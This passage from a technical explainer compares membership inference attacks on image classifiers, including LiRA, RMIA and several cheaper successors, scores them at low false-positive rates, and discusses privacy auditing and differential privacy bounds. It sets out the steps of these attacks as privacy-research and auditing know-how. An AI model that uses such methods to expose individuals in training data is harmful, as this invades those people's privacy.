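Most of the scores so far are averages that count every correct guess equally. Carlini and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure of privacy, because an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty does more harm than one that does slightly better than chance on everyone. They rescored the main label-aware attacks by the share of members each finds at a very low false-positive rate, and most did badly.

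### Why average accuracy can mislead

The running example is a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, trained on 25,000 images with the usual precautions against overfitting. Another 25,000 images served as non-members. An attack using a single threshold on the loss had a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

Of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which this attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members, so the attack did slightly worse than a coin toss. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest losses, which it classifies as non-members.

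So the attack reaches its 60% by recognising non-members. A network rarely does very badly on an image it has trained on, so a high loss is good evidence that the image is new. A low loss is much weaker evidence of membership, because many images are easy for any competent network. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attack found essentially no members, and it did no better than guessing at any false-positive rate below 20%.

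Carlini and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, even though the first is a serious breach for the users it identifies and the second is useless. The AUC is also misleading because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those above 50%, which no sensible attacker would accept. The first attack has an AUC of only about 0.51, lower than that of the loss-threshold attack.

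### The likelihood-ratio attack

Their own attack, LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack), asks whether the target's p_y is surprisingly high for this particular record. It works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of his data, arranged so that each record he wants to test is in half of the subsets. For CIFAR, Carlini and colleagues trained 256, so 128 had seen any given image and 128 hadn't.
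2. He queries every shadow model with the record and converts each p_y to its logit, log(p_y/(1 − p_y)).
3. He fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the logits from the models that trained on the record and another to the logits from those that didn't.
4. He queries the target and calculates the logit of its p_y.
5. He divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. The larger the ratio, the more likely the record is a member.

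Values of p_y bunch up near 0 and 1, so a Gaussian fits them poorly. The logit spreads them out, turning 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.9999 into 9.2, and makes their distribution roughly Gaussian.

The target returns a p_y of 0.85, a logit of 1.73, for the hospital patient with a medium stay. Suppose the logits average 1.7 in shadow models that trained on this patient and 0.4 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The ratio is then about 35, which is strong evidence of membership. Now suppose a second patient with a medium stay also gets 0.85, but is so typical that the two averages are 1.8 and 1.6. The ratio is about 1.03, so the attacker learns almost nothing. A threshold on p_y would treat the two patients identically, even with a separate threshold for each class.

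LiRA needs the true label to find p_y. In practice it also uses the rest of the vector, because Carlini and colleagues compute 1 − p_y by adding up the other classes' probabilities. Subtracting p_y from 1 directly is numerically unstable when p_y is very close to 1.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls LiRA the gold standard for high-precision inference, but says it needs hundreds of shadow models per sample. That overstates the computation required when the attacker knows in advance which records he wants to test, because he can use one set of shadow models for all of them. Each CIFAR model took about six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. If new records arrive later, he has to train new models on data that includes them. An offline version of LiRA avoids this by using only shadow models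 that weren't trained on the record and measuring how far the target model's logit lies above theirs.

### What calibration adds to the label

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and earlier attacks on the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. The table gives the share of members each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would find 0.1%. It also gives each attack's precision, calculated from those rates on the assumption that one in ten tested records is a member.

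| Attack | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-10, precision | CIFAR-100, members found | CIFAR-100, precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold on the loss | 0.0% | below 6% | 0.0% | below 6% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 0.3% | 25% | 1.6% | 64% |
| Modified entropy | 0.1% | 10% | 1.4% | 61% |
| Loss threshold for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7% | 65% | 7.4% | 89% |
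| LiRA | 8.4% | 90% | 27.6% | 97% |

All five attacks use the true label. The original attack also had all the raw scores from which the target network computes its probabilities, and its shadow models were trained on data that partly overlapped with the target's. It still found only 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10, and if one in ten people tested were members, three out of four people it flagged would be non-members. Knowing the label is therefore not enough to make an attack reliable about individuals.

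Carlini and colleagues built LiRA up from the loss threshold one step at a time on CIFAR-10, which shows where the improvement comes from. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised the share of members found from 0.0% to 1.7%. Adding the logit raised it to 1.9%, fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies of the image raised it to 8.4%. Without per-record calibration, the logit and the extra queries together found only 0.1% of members, the same as guessing.

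Ranking the attacks by balanced accuracy would have given a different order. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 56.3%, against 59.6% for the original attack, yet it found more than five times as many members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. An outlier attack by Long and colleagues had the lowest balanced accuracy, 53.5%, but found 2.2% of members at the same rate. This attack makes confident guesses only about the 10% of records that are most unlike the others.

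These figures make every attack look better than it would in practice, because the researchers picked each threshold to give the desired false-positive rate on the target itself, which requires knowing the target's non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) sets the threshold using shadow models instead. It treats each model in turn as the target, finds the thresholds that would give the chosen false-positive rate on the other models, and takes the median. These thresholds were unstable at extremely low rates, as expected, since with 25,000 non-members a rate of 0.1% allows 25 false positives but a rate of 0.001% allows less than one. A higher rate gives steadier thresholds but lower precision when members are rare.

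### Sorted posteriors at low false-positive rates

The table contains no attack on sorted posteriors, and it is hard to find a published true-positive rate for the top-three attack at a 0.1% false-positive rate. *ML-Leaks* reports precision, recall and AUC, and appeared before true-positive rates at low false-positive rates were commonly reported. In *SoK*, Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested 15 attacks, including the top-three attack, the original attack and LiRA, in 588 scenarios. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is one of their ten measures, but the paper mostly discusses rankings and the difference between true- and false-positive rates. The full results are in an online repository.

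The top-three attack ranked above or below the original one depending on how the researchers selected the test records, so a comparison on one test set doesn't settle which of these two older designs is better. Among other things, the researchers varied how far apart the target's outputs were on confidently and less confidently classified records.

Other measurements come from less useful parts of the curve. Bai and colleagues tested the top-three attack at a false-positive rate of 10%. If one in ten records were members, even an attack that found every member would have a precision of only 53% at that rate. Hintersdorf and colleagues set the threshold low enough to find 95% of members. The top-three attack then wrongly flagged between 23% and 100% of non-members, depending on the experiment.

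The top-three attack probably wouldn't do much better than the original attack's 0.3% and 1.6% on Carlini and colleagues' networks, because it has less information about each record. It could still beat those figures if the original attack's network used its inputs badly. It could also find many members at a low false-positive rate on the heavily overfitted targets in *ML-Leaks*, where members and non-members hardly overlap.

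The sorted attack mostly lacks calibration, which doesn't strictly require the true label. The quantile-regression attack on unseen classes sets a threshold for each record without using its true label. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA works about as well if the score is the raw output for the true class minus the largest raw output for any other class. When the model predicts the correct class, this score equals the gap between the top two raw outputs, which is the score the quantile-regression attack uses.

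An outsider who doesn't know the true label could therefore try LiRA with the predicted label instead. The scores would be the same for members that the target classifies correctly, which is nearly all of them in an overfitted model. Confidently misclassified non-members would produce extra false positives, though how many is an open question. Keeping labels secret may give a model's owner little protection.

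### Cheaper successors

Much of the work since LiRA has tried to get its precision without hundreds of shadow models. The best-known result is RMIA, from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. RMIA compares the record with other records as well as comparing the target with other models:

1. The attacker divides the target's p_y for the record by the average p_y that a few reference models give it. If these are 0.85 and 0.70, the ratio is 1.21.
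2. He calculates the same ratio for many random records from the population that weren't in the training data.
3. The membership score is the share of those records that the tested record beats, by a margin he can choose. If the patient's ratio is at least as high as those of 970 out of 1,000 others, the score is 0.97.

With no extra margin, the threshold sets the expected false-positive rate, so calling every record that scores above 0.95 a member should wrongly flag about 5% of non-members.

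The next table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the previous rate. In the first two rows, no reference model had trained on the tested record, while in the last row half of them had.

| Reference models | CIFAR-10, LiRA | CIFAR-10, RMIA | CIFAR-100, LiRA | CIFAR-100, RMIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48% | 1.19% | 0.54% | 2.06% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 2.91% | 2.26% | 7.05% |
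| 254 | 3.39% | 4.31% | 10.85% | 11.35% |

RMIA's lead is large when the attacker can train only a few models. With 254 models, the difference on CIFAR-100 is well within the variation between targets. The RMIA researchers also ran the published code for offline LiRA and got much weaker results than Carlini and colleagues report, as two other groups had before them. The LiRA figures in the first two rows may therefore be lower than a better implementation would achieve.

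The original quantile regression attack, from *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023), trains no shadow models but uses the true label, with the same kind of score as LiRA. Its results depend heavily on the dataset. According to figures compiled by Jebreel and colleagues, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found 27.7% of members on ImageNet but only 0.18% on CIFAR-10.

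*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* reduces the computation needed to train shadow models. It trains one large network with several interchangeable parts, called experts, in each layer, and treats every path through the network as a shadow model. Three layers with four experts each would give 64 paths. Each training record updates only a fixed random selection of paths, so some paths have trained on it and others haven't. Extra penalties during training keep the paths from becoming too similar. The researchers report attacks about as strong as those using separate shadow models, with much less computation. They had first tried making extra shadow models by deleting random weights from existing ones, but this helped little because the copies shared the originals' training data and added little variety.

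Training even one extra model can be impractical if the target is very large. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) train none. They compare the target's score for a record with its scores for similar records that it didn't train on, whereas offline LiRA uses other models' scores for the same record. The similar records are either test images of the same class or versions of the original image altered with Stable Diffusion.

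The neighbours mustn't be too similar to the original image. If the target has memorised an image, it will also be unusually confident about a near copy, so the original won't stand out. Rita and colleagues found that the attack was stronger when they scored the neighbours on an early checkpoint, a copy of the target saved before it had memorised much.

Their attack clearly beat an earlier method that also uses a single model, and came much closer to matching attacks that use reference models. But they tested it on images they had deliberately mislabeled, which are easier to detect than ordinary members. They also report only the best result from 36 combinations of settings for the generated neighbours. An auditor who planted the images can choose the best setting because he knows which guesses are right, but an outside attacker can't.

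*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (September 2026), the latest attempt to improve on LiRA's statistics, combines a Gaussian likelihood ratio with calibration against the population. It reports a true-positive rate over 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

The original design is now used mainly as a baseline. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* compares it with a power-based attack, and on convolutional networks the two attacks' AUCs differed by 0.006 to 0.116. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much of the signal in the probabilities also appears in the power consumption. It can't show how much the model leaks in the worst case, because the baseline doesn't calibrate for each record.

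### The case that the threat is overstated

Jebreel and colleagues think researchers have overstated the threat from all these attacks. Besides their argument about what an attacker could learn from membership, they set four conditions an attack must meet to be a real threat. They applied these conditions to 13 attacks, for a total of 61 cases when counting each dataset separately.

| Condition | Requirement | Met by |
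| --- | --- | --- |
| The target isn't overfitted | Generalization gap of at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 cases with enough information |
| The target is competitive | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published | 12 of 50 |
| The attack is reliable | Precision of at least 95% when 10% of records are members | 16 of 61 |
| The attack is affordable | Cost not rated high, a rating they give to any attack that needs two or more extra models | 5 of the 13 attacks |

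No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. LiRA on CIFAR-10 came fairly close. It was reliable, and the gap was exactly 10 points, but the target's test accuracy was 90%, compared with 99.5% for the best published model, and the attack used up to 256 shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues add that attacks often flag different records when the target is retrained. They conclude that owners whose data don't meet the paper's conditions for sensitive disclosure should avoid protections that make the model less useful.

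The first two conditions are about the experiments. If researchers tested an attack only on poor models, we don't know whether it works on good ones. Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence, because they also attacked CIFAR-10 models that others had trained on the full training set and published as state of the art. On a ResNet-34, LiRA found about 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 4% when the shadow models had a different design. If one in ten records were members, finding 5% of them would give a precision of about 85%, which is far better than guessing but below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require.

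Whether the computing requirement is practical depends on the target model. Almost no one could train hundreds of copies of a large commercial model, but doing so for a small one is feasible and takes about a day of computing. The requirement also matters less in an audit, where the owner already has the data and the training code.

The main disagreement is about whose risk counts. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack successful if it reliably exposes even a few users in a sensitive dataset, and those users are unlikely to be typical. When they added 1,000 unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training data, the shadow models' outputs separated members from non-members much more clearly for these images than for ordinary ones, and most clearly for mislabeled images. In a hospital's data, the equivalent might be a patient with a rare combination of conditions. Knolle and colleagues similarly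 found that aggregate scores understate the risk to some patients. A person exposed by the released model is no better off because another training run would have exposed someone else.

Jebreel and colleagues make a good case against treating high average accuracy on badly overfitted benchmark models as evidence of danger. Their case for leaving out protection is weaker because it relies on conditions that nobody has tested properly. The review also provides little information about sorted posteriors, because it rates *ML-Leaks* only by its threshold on the largest posterior or entropy and doesn't assess the top-three attack.

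### Auditing a model and simulating an outsider

An owner auditing a model knows far more than any attacker considered so far. The owner has every true label, the list of members, the training code and plenty of similar data. Rita and colleagues recommend their early-checkpoint method mainly for internal audits because an owner can save copies of the model during training, which outsiders will rarely have.

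An owner who runs the top-three attack discards most of this. That makes sense if the owner wants to know what a particular outsider could do, such as somebody who has a patient's admission record but doesn't know how long the patient stayed. A high score shows that the model leaks even to that outsider. The owner can't use a low score to certify that the model leaks little, because somebody who knew the label, or who calibrated for each record, might still succeed.

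A low score from LiRA isn't a certificate either, because a stronger attack may exist. Any attack gives a lower bound on leakage, and better attacks give higher bounds. Audits of differential privacy make this explicit. As Rita and colleagues describe it, the auditor adds many test records, known as canaries, to a single training run and then tries to tell from the model which records were in the training data. His success puts a lower bound on ε. Rearranging the limit TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ gives

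ε ≥ log((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose an owner claimed an ε of 3 for a model as leaky as Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The original attack found 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If we ignore δ and sampling error, that gives a lower bound on ε of log 3, or 1.1, which is consistent with the claim. LiRA found 8.4% at the same false-positive rate, which gives a lower bound of log 84, or 4.4, and refutes the claim.

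### Tools and official guidance

Carlini and colleagues write that ready-made attack libraries are the basis of most privacy testing of models in production. The choice of attack in those libraries therefore affects many audits. The TensorFlow Privacy repository includes code for LiRA, and the Privacy Meter repository includes code for RMIA. Both attacks need the true label.

A library's name doesn't show which attack somebody ran, though, and neither does the paper it cites, as the correctness bit in *ML-Doctor* shows. Niu and colleagues list the top-three attack among those that need the true label, but it needs true labels only to train the shadow model, not for the record under test. Before relying on a score from these libraries, or from another such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an owner should check whether the attack receives the true labels, whether it calibrates for each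 record, and whether the tool reports results at a low false-positive rate.

Like the ICO, the US standards agency NIST takes membership inference seriously. Jebreel and colleagues report that NIST treats it as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data. To support their cost condition, they cite Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which an assessment of disclosure risk should consider the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, including the cost, the time and the available technology.

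The same test could make a label-free result relevant if outsiders can't obtain the labels. The owner would have to show that they can't, which is difficult when the label is something like the length of a hospital stay, because the patient's family, employer and insurer may all know it.
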